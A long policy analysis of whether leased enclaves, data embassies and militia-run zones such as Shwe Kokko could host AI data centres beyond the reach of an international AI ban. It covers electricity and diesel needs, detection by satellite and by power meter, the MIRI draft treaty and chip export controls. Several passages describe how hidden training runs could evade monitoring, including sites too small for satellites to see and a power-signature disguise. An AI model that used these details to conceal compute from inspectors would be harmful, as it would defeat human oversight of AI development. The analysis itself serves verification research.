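Saudi Arabia has proposed to offer this kind of protection on a commercial scale. The finance minister announced the plan at Davos in January 2025 (Reed Smith, *A new framework for data embassies*). The Saudi regulator for communications, space and technology published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 and gave the public a month to comment (CST, 2025). O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, notes that the draft mentions AI only in its title. Its text refers to "advanced technologies", which could cover almost any data centre.

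The draft proposes three kinds of hub. In a private hub, which is close to the Estonian model, a foreign government runs its own data centre in Saudi Arabia with privileges like those of an embassy. Saudi officials may enter only in an emergency such as a fire. In an extended hub, an approved company runs the data centre on the foreign government's behalf, and that government must guarantee that the company complies with the relevant laws, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. Both kinds need an agreement between the two states.

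A virtual hub departs further from local law, because each customer's data come under the law of the foreign state where the customer is based, even though a local provider runs the data centre. That state's courts can order the provider to disclose or preserve the data, and Saudi authorities help to enforce final orders unless the orders threaten the kingdom's vital interests. Unlike Próspera's choice of regulations, a virtual hub would bring in the foreign state's courts as well as its rules.

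Saudi ministers could end any of these arrangements to protect national security or after a break in diplomatic relations. Yates (2025), in *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law*, reports that the privileges would then continue for a transition period of 120 days for virtual hubs, or of a length agreed between the two states for the others. A Saudi authority would keep a register of all the hubs. The draft also requires private hubs to follow international law.

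None of this appears to be in force. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes the law as a draft that the kingdom has not enacted. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), a July survey of the AI policies the kingdom had issued since March, leaves it out of its summary. The omission is weak evidence, but a law meant to attract the world's cloud companies would probably have been publicised.

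Other countries besides Saudi Arabia have taken up the idea. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that applies foreign law to the data of foreign cloud customers. In 2023 India's finance minister proposed to host other countries' data embassies in GIFT City, a special economic zone in Gujarat.

### Escaping the state or adding a second one

HavenCo tried to free its customers from every state's authority, while a data embassy gives one state authority over servers located in another. Comparing them on the five powers shows how differently they worked.

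| Power | HavenCo on Sealand | Estonia's data embassy |
|---|---|---|
| Land | The Bates family occupied the fort, in waters Britain claimed | Luxembourg owns the building and leases space to Estonia |
| Entry | The Bates family decided | Estonia decides, except in emergencies |
| Armed force | The family had guns but relied on Britain against serious attack | Luxembourg protects the site |
| Utilities | Generators on the fort, network links from outside companies | Luxembourg provides a working data centre |
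| Law and revenue | The family made the rules and was owed payments | Estonia controls its data, and Luxembourg collects rent |

HavenCo held almost none of these powers itself. The family controlled the fort, although HavenCo's business plan had predicted that "once we will have taken occupation of his island, we will control Sealand". The company had no other site to move to.

Estonia also holds only a small part of the total, but the promise it relies on comes from a state with courts, a reputation and reasons to want good relations. A data embassy is therefore much more useful to a government with a legitimate purpose than to somebody who wants to hide from governments altogether, since two governments know about the site and have agreed in writing what it is for.

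### What would follow under an AI prohibition

A platform like Sealand could not join an AI prohibition, because no state recognises it, but it could still be subject to one. If Britain joined, it would be responsible for Sealand, which lies within British waters. Building a platform farther out would not help much, since coastal states have exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands in their economic zones, which can extend 200 nautical miles from shore.

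Whether a data embassy could shelter AI data centres from a ban depends on which of the two states, the host or the guest, had joined the ban. The guest state is the one whose servers or law the agreement protects.

If both states had joined a prohibition, both would have to comply. The guest could inspect the room, and the host could monitor the site's electricity use, which could help reveal AI training because training advanced AI takes far more power than storing land records. But each government might leave the checking to the other, or the guest might use its immunity to hide cheating. A prohibition could address this by requiring both states to declare the accelerators at such a site and requiring the guest to admit international inspectors. The inspectors could start with a public register like the one in the Saudi draft.

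The hardest case is one where the host has joined the ban treaty and the guest has not. The host would be responsible for a site that it had promised not to enter. Under an agreement like Luxembourg's, it could object that training AI has nothing to do with the agreed purpose of hosting a state's data. That argument is good if the agreement is as narrow as Estonia's, but much weaker if the agreement broadly covers "advanced technologies". The clause on international law might not help the host, because the guest could reply that a treaty it never signed does not bind it.

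The host could also call a dangerous training run an emergency and send people in, but the drafters were evidently thinking of fires, and the guest would contest the host's interpretation before the arbitrators. Cutting off the electricity would stop the training quickly, but would probably break the promise to provide a working data centre. Giving notice is the safest legal route, but 24 months is long enough to train several models in succession. The Saudi draft's 120 days for virtual hubs would be much better, though still long enough to train one model. A host should therefore renegotiate its data embassy agreements before it joins a prohibition, while it still has time to wait out the notice period.

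If the guest country had joined the ban but the host had not, the guest's ban could still apply inside the host country. In a private hub, the guest government runs the servers and can turn them off. In a virtual hub, a customer from a member state would remain subject to its home law, and its home courts could order the provider to hand over evidence. But the customer could move its legal seat to a country outside the ban. Saudi Arabia would still have to approve that country's law for the hub, and might willingly do so if it wanted the business.

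If neither country had joined, the special legal status would add almost nothing, because ordinary data centres in both could already do the forbidden work. Member states would have to rely on their control of chips, diplomatic pressure, and the same power over companies that defeated HavenCo's sales pitch. A developer that wants to sell its AI in member states needs staff, bank accounts and customers there, and those states' courts can order it to stop, wherever the servers are. That power would not work against a government that trained AI for its own use and did not plan to sell it.

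## What an AI data centre would need from an enclave

An AI data centre needs electricity, cooling and people who can repair it, whatever law protects it. HavenCo ran its few servers on generators, but an AI data centre needs far more power. Shwe Kokko could probably power a site with 1,000 accelerators today. Unless a government connected it to a national grid, a site with 100,000 would burn more fuel than OR, a Thai fuel company, used to sell to all of Myanmar.

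### Power per accelerator

A simple multiplication gives the electricity a site needs:

> site power = number of accelerators × power per accelerator × overhead for cooling

The power per accelerator includes its share of the rest of the server, such as the ordinary processors, memory and fans. The overhead covers cooling and electrical losses, so an overhead of 1.6 means these add 60 per cent to the servers' power use.

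Nvidia's H100 is an older chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. According to Parshall (2026), *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 per chip. Parshall adds 60 per cent for cooling, which brings the total to about 2 kilowatts per chip. In practice servers run below their rating, and Parshall puts actual use nearer 1.6 kilowatts.

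Newer chips use more power. An H100 alone draws 700 watts, a B300 1,400 and a Rubin, the 2026 generation, 2,300, according to a chart in MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026). The research group Epoch AI estimates that a whole site draws about 2.44 times as much as its accelerators alone. At that ratio, a site would need about 3.4 kilowatts for each B300 and 5.6 for each Rubin.

But the newer chips also do more computing. Parshall calculates that an eight-chip B200 server matches about 18 H100s and draws about 18 kilowatts with cooling, or 1 kilowatt for each H100 it replaces. So 2 kilowatts per chip is too low for a building full of new chips, but 2 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing is about twice what they need.

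At 2 kilowatts each, 1,000 accelerators need 2 megawatts, 10,000 need 20 and 100,000 need 200. Even 200 megawatts is small compared with the leading AI sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. These figures exclude cooling. If Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling is added to New Carlisle's figure, the 200-megawatt site would be about a sixth as large. The gap is also growing, since the record for a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

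An ordinary commercial data centre is a fairer comparison for an enclave. Tuoi Tre News' *$480mn hyperscale data center complex breaks ground in Ho Chi Minh City* (2026) reports that builders there have just started work on a 60-megawatt data centre, expandable to 90. A data centre with 10,000 accelerators would be rather small by comparison.

### Running on diesel

A large generator burns about 0.27 litres of diesel per kilowatt-hour. The truck numbers below are based on an assumed load of 18,000 litres, the average for the two diesel trucks that Thai customs seized at Mae Sot in June 2026.

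| Accelerators | Site power | Diesel a day | Truckloads a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 MW | 13,000 litres | Less than 1 |
| 10,000 | 20 MW | 130,000 litres | About 7 |
| 100,000 | 200 MW | 1.3 million litres | About 72 |

The smallest site would use a quarter of the 8 megawatts that Shwe Kokko used to buy from Thailand under contract. Four of the large generators in the town's business district could power the site, with a fifth as a spare. The town already brings in more fuel than the site would need, so nobody would have to set up a new smuggling route.

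A site with 10,000 accelerators would need as much electricity as Thailand was supplying to three border towns before it cut them off in February 2025. Generating that much would take 3.9 million litres of fuel a month, roughly a fifth to a quarter of what OR used to sell to Myanmar. A militia could perhaps obtain this while the border was open. But to keep running through a three-month blockade, the site would have to store about 12 million litres in tanks that would be hard to hide.

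The largest site would need 39 million litres of fuel a month, at least twice what OR used to sell to the country. A militia that has to get its fuel past a hostile neighbour could not realistically supply that much.

Paying for diesel would be less of a problem than getting it delivered. When Thailand stopped supplies, diesel in Payathonzu rose from 35 to 60 baht a litre (about $1 to $1.80), according to The Phuket News' *Myanmar towns powered down but not out* (2025). At the higher price, fuel for 10,000 accelerators would cost about $84 million a year. The site itself would cost some $600 million to build, on Epoch AI's estimates, so an operator that could afford the chips could probably afford the diesel too.

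### The Lao grid

Laos appears to have plenty of electricity. Ang (2026), in *Vikrom Kromadit built his industrial park empire in Thailand and Vietnam*, reports that the country has over 12 gigawatts of capacity at more than 80 hydroelectric plants and exports about 80 per cent of its electricity. A 200-megawatt data centre would use less than 2 per cent of that capacity.

However, independent producers sell most of this power to neighbouring countries, over lines that largely bypass local communities, and Lao households have frequent blackouts. The state utility, EDL, supplies the domestic market and has been a net importer of electricity since 2021. At peak times it needed up to 600 megawatts of extra capacity, according to the South China Morning Post (2024).

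The shortage is worst in the dry season, when the rivers are low. Laos then buys electricity from Thailand, according to *Securing Affordable Energy*, a study by the regional research institute ERIA. A data centre in the Golden Triangle zone might therefore rely partly on Thai electricity for some of the year, even if EDL billed it for the power.

Cryptocurrency mining provides the best evidence of what Laos will supply to a large computing site. After China banned cryptocurrency activity in September 2021, Laos launched a pilot programme and offered miners cheaper electricity in the rainy season, according to 1619 Education. Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that miners had to use at least 10 megawatts under renewable six-year contracts with EDL and deposit $5 million with the central bank. Mining demand was once 500 megawatts, enough for about 250,000 accelerators. Laos has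 therefore already supplied more power for computing than the biggest site considered here would need, although that power was spread over many places.

Six-year contracts did not protect the miners. During a severe drought, EDL began to prioritise local supply and exports. By October 2025 mining demand had fallen to 150 megawatts, and the government was considering cutting the miners off entirely by early 2026, according to The Star's *Laos plans to pull plug on crypto miners by early 2026* (2025). The German broadcaster DW attributes the change to how few jobs mining created and how much power it used in the dry season.

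Laos may welcome AI developers more than crypto miners. *Laos to end electricity supply to crypto miners by 2026* (Poddar, 2025) lists AI data centres among the industries that the government wants to supply instead. But a developer would then be buying its power from the Lao state, which could cut it off if Laos joined a ban. The developer would also have little reason to choose a casino town over an ordinary industrial park. Ang describes one such park of 31.5 square kilometres, run by the Thai company Amata, beside a station on the railway to China.

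Laos has already shown near the Golden Triangle that it can reduce electricity supply quickly. After the Thai power cut of February 2025, officials expected Tachileik to import more electricity from Laos. Two days later, Laos announced it was reducing its supply to the town from 30 megawatts to 13, according to Khaosod English's *Thailand Sets Six-Month Timeline for Myanmar Border Power Cut, Begins Review* (2025). The 17 megawatts it withdrew would have run more than 8,000 accelerators.

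The Golden Triangle zone's electricity use does not appear to be public. The zone could presumably supply another 2 megawatts, since a large hotel and casino can use that much. EDL would probably have to know what it was supplying if a data centre used 20 megawatts, and a 200-megawatt data centre would need new infrastructure. Thailand's power authority, EGAT, is building connection points of 150 and 250 megawatts for data centres in Thailand, and a site with 100,000 accelerators would need almost all the capacity of one of these.

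Shwe Kokko cannot rely on Myanmar's grid. In November 2026 Frontier Myanmar reported an official projection of a 30 per cent electricity shortfall for the coming summer.

### What each size could do

Developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to outside estimates. The table shows how long H100s would take to complete runs of different sizes, using Parshall's assumptions that the chips work at 40 per cent of their top speed and never stop.

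| Accelerators | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 months | 4 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 | Under 2 days | 15 days | 5 months |

Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, and could do 10²⁷ operations in about two weeks. No enclave in this region has enough electricity of its own to compete with that. As long as the leading companies are free to train models, anyone using 10,000 accelerators in a border town would fall further behind them every month.

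A prohibition would change this, because the leaders would have to stop. Parshall uses a formula for the longest training run worth starting. A developer that waits can use better chips, better methods and more money, so beyond a certain length a run that starts later will overtake one that starts now. If these three improve at yearly rates g₁, g₂ and g₃, the longest sensible run in years is

> T = 1 / (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)

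At today's rates, T is about four and a half months. Parshall assumes that under a strict agreement, chips would improve by 6 per cent a year and methods by 50 per cent, while spending would grow by 3 per cent. The formula uses the natural logarithm of each yearly growth factor, so the sum is ln 1.06 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.03, or about 0.49, and T is about two years.

In two years, 1,000 H100s could do about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the estimate for training GPT-4, and 10,000 could do ten times as much. A patient developer could therefore train a serious model in an enclave, but it would not match the best models of 2026 unless methods improved a great deal. These figures are optimistic because they leave out breakdowns and failed experiments. The site would also have to stay open for two years. The Golden Triangle zone has lasted much longer, but Thailand took O'Smach in under three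 weeks.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data, needs much less. It can make the model better at one task, for example, or remove its safety restrictions. A developer who starts from a downloadable model avoids most of the cost because someone else has already done the main training run.

Inference on a downloadable model can need even less. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory and draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American homes. A model with a trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, takes up 1,000 gigabytes if each number occupies one byte, so it would just fit. A site with 1,000 accelerators could run about 60 copies of the model, each answering many requests at once, and might fit on one floor of a casino hotel.

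The size of the forbidden activity therefore matters more than the type of enclave. Shwe Kokko poses little threat to a ban on only the largest training runs, but a ban that also covered fine-tuning or inference would have to be enforced inside individual buildings.

### Cooling, staff and the risk of seizure

Cooling would be awkward but possible. Parshall says it adds 30 to 110 per cent to the power bill, and the figure is likely to be towards the upper end in a hot, humid river valley. H100 servers can be cooled with enough ordinary air conditioning, but newer systems produce far more heat per rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* gives about 120 kilowatts for a rack of Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin, and up to 600 kilowatts for racks due in late 2027.

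A Rubin rack with 72 chips draws 190 to 230 kilowatts, weighs about 1.8 tonnes and uses only liquid cooling, according to Hashrate Index, an industry site. Few scam offices could house one without rebuilding. But its cooling water can enter at up to 45°C, so it needs no chillers in most climates. Once the pipes are installed, the newest equipment could be easier to cool in Myanmar than older equipment.

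Internet access matters more for inference than for training. During a normal training run the accelerators exchange results about once a second, so developers keep them together and this traffic stays inside the site. The outside link mainly brings in data and sends out the finished model. A 1,000-gigabyte model would take about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits a second. Cutting the cable would therefore not stop a training run already under way, but an inference business would lose its remote customers at once.

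Repairs are harder to avoid. Parshall estimates that every 16 accelerators need about one visit from a technician a year. A site with 1,000 accelerators would therefore need roughly one repair a week, which one or two people could handle, while a site with 100,000 would need about 17 a day and a steady supply of spare parts. Captive workers like those in the scam offices would be a poor choice for this work because they could easily wreck the equipment. Skilled engineers could be hard to recruit, since they can find good jobs in places without a militia.

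An investor might worry most about losing the whole investment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of an AI data centre at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power. At that rate, the three sites would cost roughly $60 million, $600 million and $6 billion. A site with 10,000 accelerators could cost more to build than the town of Shwe Kokko did, based on Cheng's estimate for the town.

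About two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre is computers and network equipment, which soldiers could carry off and sell. The militia protecting the data centre would be best placed to rob it, and the owner would have little recourse in court. HavenCo's founder lost his computers to a landlord far weaker than a militia. A data centre would also be hard to move before a raid. Scam bosses can pack up their laptops and phones, but moving 10,000 accelerators, with their cooling and generators, would take much longer.

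These risks would deter a commercial developer more than a government or a criminal group that had no legal place to build. They are also much smaller for a site worth $60 million, which a single rich backer could afford to lose.

### Detection from satellites

Epoch AI identifies AI data centres in satellite images by looking for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It can estimate a site's power from the number and size of the cooling units. At a Google data centre in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

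The method can also go badly wrong. Epoch AI first estimated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one type of cooling for another. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI estimates that its list covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent, and says that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. It gets many of its leads from permits and news stories, and an enclave might produce neither.

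Satellite images can still help check developers' claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in Memphis and in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with company announcements and found that the two did not always match.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that the smallest site satellites could detect would draw about 10 megawatts. The paper equates this to 10,000 H100s, which allows only 1 kilowatt for each. A site of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3 per cent of smaller American commercial buildings have a cooling tower, so such a small building with so much cooling equipment would look unusual.

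The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a data centre with only 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt detection limit is based on one piece of open research, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than the program.

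Data centres are even harder to identify by satellite in a casino town, because its many hotels also have chillers on the roof and generators behind them. The 8 megawatts that Shwe Kokko used to buy is also below the detection limit. The sites an enclave could most easily power are therefore roughly the ones satellites are likely to miss.

But the limit comes from having to search a whole country. Shwe Kokko is small, and Myanmar Witness has already matched individual buildings there with satellite images. Analysts who watched a few known enclaves closely could list every new chiller and fuel tank, at least when the sky was clear. Somebody would still have to go inside the suspicious buildings to confirm what they contained.

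Heat is another clue, since almost all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart (2025), suggests looking for buildings that stay at the same temperature all day. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes satellite heat images with a resolution of 3.5 metres. That mine uses 700 megawatts, 350 times as much as 1,000 accelerators. A small site would be much fainter, and casinos also run their air conditioning all night. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites could tell an AI data centre from any other kind.

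### Detection from electricity use

Electricity meters can reveal far smaller sites. Parshall concluded that American utilities could usually find as few as 16 hidden H100s if the site had its own meter, because it would use a lot of power at a steady rate day and night. Utilities already do similar work. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with what its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

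A data centre that draws power through a larger customer's meter is harder to detect, and Parshall proposes random inspections to address this. The study also excludes sites that generate their own electricity. Both gaps are serious for an enclave. Shwe Kokko has hundreds of generators whose output no utility measures. In the Golden Triangle zone, the developer built the local network, so if EDL supplies it, the utility may know only the zone's total consumption. A 20-megawatt rise in that total would stand out, but a 2-megawatt rise might be mistaken for a new hotel's demand.

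A power meter can also help show what the computers are doing. In training, accelerators calculate together and then exchange results, so the power they draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

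Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising the training. Only one worked. It hid up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but a full day of readings was still enough to detect at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing for the same result.

These are impressive numbers, but they come from simulated power readings, not a real data centre. Other machines with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm. The method also needs a meter that the operator cannot tamper with, and whoever controls an enclave's gate can refuse to allow one. A host state could meter the power line outside the gate, but this would help only if the site used that line.

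*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) recommends combining satellite images with inspections of suspect sites and asking the companies that supply data centres for their records. Supplier records seem more promising for an enclave, because it would have to bring in cooling systems and large generators. Fuel deliveries can also be traced, and seven extra trucks a day on one road would be easy to notice, though one extra truck a day would not.

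Workers could also reveal a data centre. Former workers have provided much of the evidence about scam compounds, though a site with 1,000 accelerators would employ far fewer people. Parshall points out that electricians and internet providers might also notice an unusual installation.

### Reported data centres

There appear to be no public reports of an AI data centre in the Golden Triangle zone. Accounts of Shwe Kokko, Mong La, Boten and O'Smach describe casinos, hotels and scam offices, but no AI data centre. This is good evidence that nobody has built a large one. Visitors could have missed a small one, because most of them were looking for fraud and would not have found a locked room full of servers remarkable.

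The large AI sites in Southeast Asia are in ordinary commercial locations. The two sites that Epoch AI highlights outside the United States are both in Malaysia, and one of them, at Nusajaya in Johor, has a listed capacity of 473 megawatts. Developers can still build legally in places with reliable grids, so they have no reason yet to build in an enclave where they would have to deal with a militia. The absence of large AI sites from the enclaves in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what would happen under a ban.

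## How an AI prohibition would bind or miss a leased enclave

A lease would not exempt an enclave from an AI prohibition that its host state had joined. Enforcement there would be harder, and would depend mostly on which state is the host and how small a computing site the agreement covers. The main proposals do not discuss privately run enclaves, so applying them to Shwe Kokko or the Golden Triangle zone requires inference.

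### Why a lease creates no exemption

Under Article 29 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is "binding upon each party in respect of its entire territory" unless the treaty shows a different intention or the parties establish one in some other way, as *Symposium on the VCLT, ILC and Investor-State Disputes* explains. States have mostly used this exception for overseas territories. Negotiators could stop a government from using it to exempt a special economic zone by banning territorial exclusions in the treaty.

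Under Article 27, a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, so Laos could not answer a complaint by citing its zone decrees or its contract with Kings Romans. The contract would still matter between Laos and the company, which might claim damages, as Próspera's developer has done against Honduras.

### The MIRI draft agreement

One of the most detailed proposals is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI is a US non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, and a technical body would keep the registers and coordinate monitoring. Each member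 would have to prevent prohibited development "within their borders and jurisdictions", which plainly includes leased land.

The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. For models that existed before the agreement, the limit on further training would be 10²³ operations, because nobody can recall models already downloaded.

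These limits are low. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times the main limit, and training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times. Scher and colleagues set the limits below the level at which they expect AI to become dangerous, to leave a margin for improvements in training methods.

Other proposals are much looser. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would ban training above 10²⁵ operations. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, both from 2025, would set the ban at 10²⁷ and would require a licence from 10²⁵.

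The choice of compute limit matters a great deal for an enclave. A site with 1,000 H100s, which Shwe Kokko could probably power, would pass MIRI's limit in about two weeks and Al Ramiah and colleagues' in five months, but would need 40 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Registering and inspecting chips

Under the MIRI draft, any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) must be in a declared, monitored facility. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would hand over a register of these clusters, with their locations, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. The government would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

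A site with 1,000 H100s would have more than sixty times the limit. But 16 H100s are exactly at the limit, so their owner would not have to declare them, and they have just enough memory to run a trillion-parameter model. The draft mainly targets training and would let people keep using existing models, though only under supervision on larger clusters.

Inspectors would have continuous access to declared sites. If they could not verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to get from an airport with scheduled international flights to any site within 12 hours. The Golden Triangle zone would probably meet that standard, but its guards could be a bigger obstacle than the distance.

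The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. The host state would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and meanwhile officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. This would be much stricter than the Lao crackdown of August 2024, which gave illegal businesses sixteen days' notice. However, the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, and no country would have to accept more than 20 a year, which is enough to check a few suspicious buildings but not every hotel in a casino town.

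The draft also offers protection and asylum to people who report violations, which could help with an enclave that inspectors cannot enter.

Scher and colleagues propose finding the largest sites first. The training times below assume that the chips run at half their top speed, slightly faster than in the two-week estimate above.

| H100s at the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for finding sites of this size |
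|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 100 times fewer than 10,000, or 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The inspection deadlines fall just before a site of each size could finish a banned run. Few host states could get past an enclave's guards that quickly. Even the Thai army took nearly three weeks to capture O'Smach. A late inspection would give the site time to go past the limit, though this would not necessarily be a disaster, because the drafters set the limit well below the level they consider dangerous.

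### States outside the agreement

The draft's main offer to governments is that members may keep using AI chips under supervision. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to anyone outside the agreement. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member states, where inspectors would monitor it, although the draft suggests that members could stop such rentals too.

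MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) explains that members would not have to enforce the ban on non-members themselves, but would have to "assist, or not impede" reasonable efforts by others to do so. If Thailand had joined, for example, it could not obstruct reasonable measures against an AI site in a neighbouring country that had not.

Members also could not fund, host or supervise prohibited research. This rule is meant to cover cases such as a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. It would also cover an investor in a member state who paid for a laboratory in an enclave, which matters because few enclaves could finance or staff one alone.

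### Diplomacy in late 2026

No government has adopted anything like the MIRI draft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still acknowledged in the conference version, published in July, that the political will did not exist. Martin and Kelly (2026) address part of the problem in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, arguing that governments can limit advanced AI development in ways that independent auditors can check.

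The most prominent recent call came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who asked countries at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His proposal would regulate AI development rather than ban it. He suggested starting with a set of safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

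The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also warned that military uses of AI were within reach of non-state armed groups, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A framework that dealt only with governments and large companies would do little to restrain a militia like the one at Shwe Kokko.

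The United States and China have agreed on something narrower. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that their presidents want people to stay involved in major military decisions, but that neither side has explained how this will work. In September, technology executives convened by President Trump signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026). A ban led by both countries therefore still looks distant, although they are discussing AI risks.

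### Four host states

Honduras is the nearest example of a state willing and able to enforce. In September 2026 the Honduran state's lawyer filed a criminal complaint accusing two Próspera officials of treason, and Próspera has no armed force to keep inspectors out. If Honduras joined a ban, it could probably get inspectors into a suspected AI site within 24 hours. The developer could sue, and fear of a large award might discourage Honduras from joining.

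Laos is the best example of a state that profits from ignoring what happens in a zone. It owns part of the Golden Triangle venture, and Kings Romans pays the officials who supervise the zone. If an AI company paid well, those officials might leave its site off the register. But Lao police have shown that they can enter the zone, and they have acted most forcefully there when China wanted them to. As a leader of the MIRI agreement, China could demand an inspection, which Laos would find hard to refuse.

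The same arrangement could also protect a site, because Beijing could veto the inspection if it had its own reasons to leave an enclave alone. The United States would then have to rely on its own intelligence and on measures that don't require China's prior approval.

Myanmar's government does not control Shwe Kokko or Mong La. It could sign a ban in good faith and still be unable to let inspectors in. The draft would require it to prevent prohibited training anyway, so Myanmar could be in breach from the first day. Sanctions on the government would do little to make a militia admit inspectors, and might persuade the government to stay out of the agreement.

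Negotiators could instead deal with the militia directly. Scher and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement for Taiwan, which already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the main nuclear treaty. The Swiss organisation Geneva Call has also set a precedent with armed groups by persuading dozens of them to sign pledges against landmines. An agreement with the Karen National Army would be harder to defend politically, because it would reward a group that several governments have sanctioned. It would also need a way to make the militia comply.

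Cambodia's conduct over O'Smach is close to the case of a state outside an AI treaty, though no existing case matches it exactly. According to the Thai army, Cambodia did not answer requests for joint inspections, and its government described one of the scam complexes as just a hotel. A state outside the treaty would have no duty to admit inspectors. It would not need an enclave, since it could put the data centre beside a reliable power station. An enclave would mainly help it deny responsibility.

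A member could also leave, but the draft requires 12 months' notice and the removal or destruction of the country's larger chip clusters before departure. The draft acknowledges that this would be hard to enforce, and cites North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

### Export licences and location checks

Governments can restrict an enclave's chip supply without the host's consent. Under US Commerce Department rules issued in October 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Laos, Cambodia or Myanmar. The department would normally refuse a licence for a country under a US arms embargo, such as Myanmar, but was more willing to approve sales to Laos. The rules also covered buyers headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery, which could affect a Hong Kong company like Kings Romans. The US has changed its chip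 controls several times since, so some of these terms may no longer apply.

Chip controls have a good chance of working because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and the memory and machines they require. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the chips, three companies make the special memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track new chips from the factory, or stop production if tracking failed.

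The main weakness is the stock of chips that companies have already sold. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A site with 1,000 chips would need only 0.1 per cent of those. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite American controls.

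Location checks could help find chips after they are sold. A manufacturer could update a chip's built-in software so that the chip regularly reported its location. But current chips lack this feature, owners could decline the update, and a capable government could probably defeat the checks. The drafters cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop.

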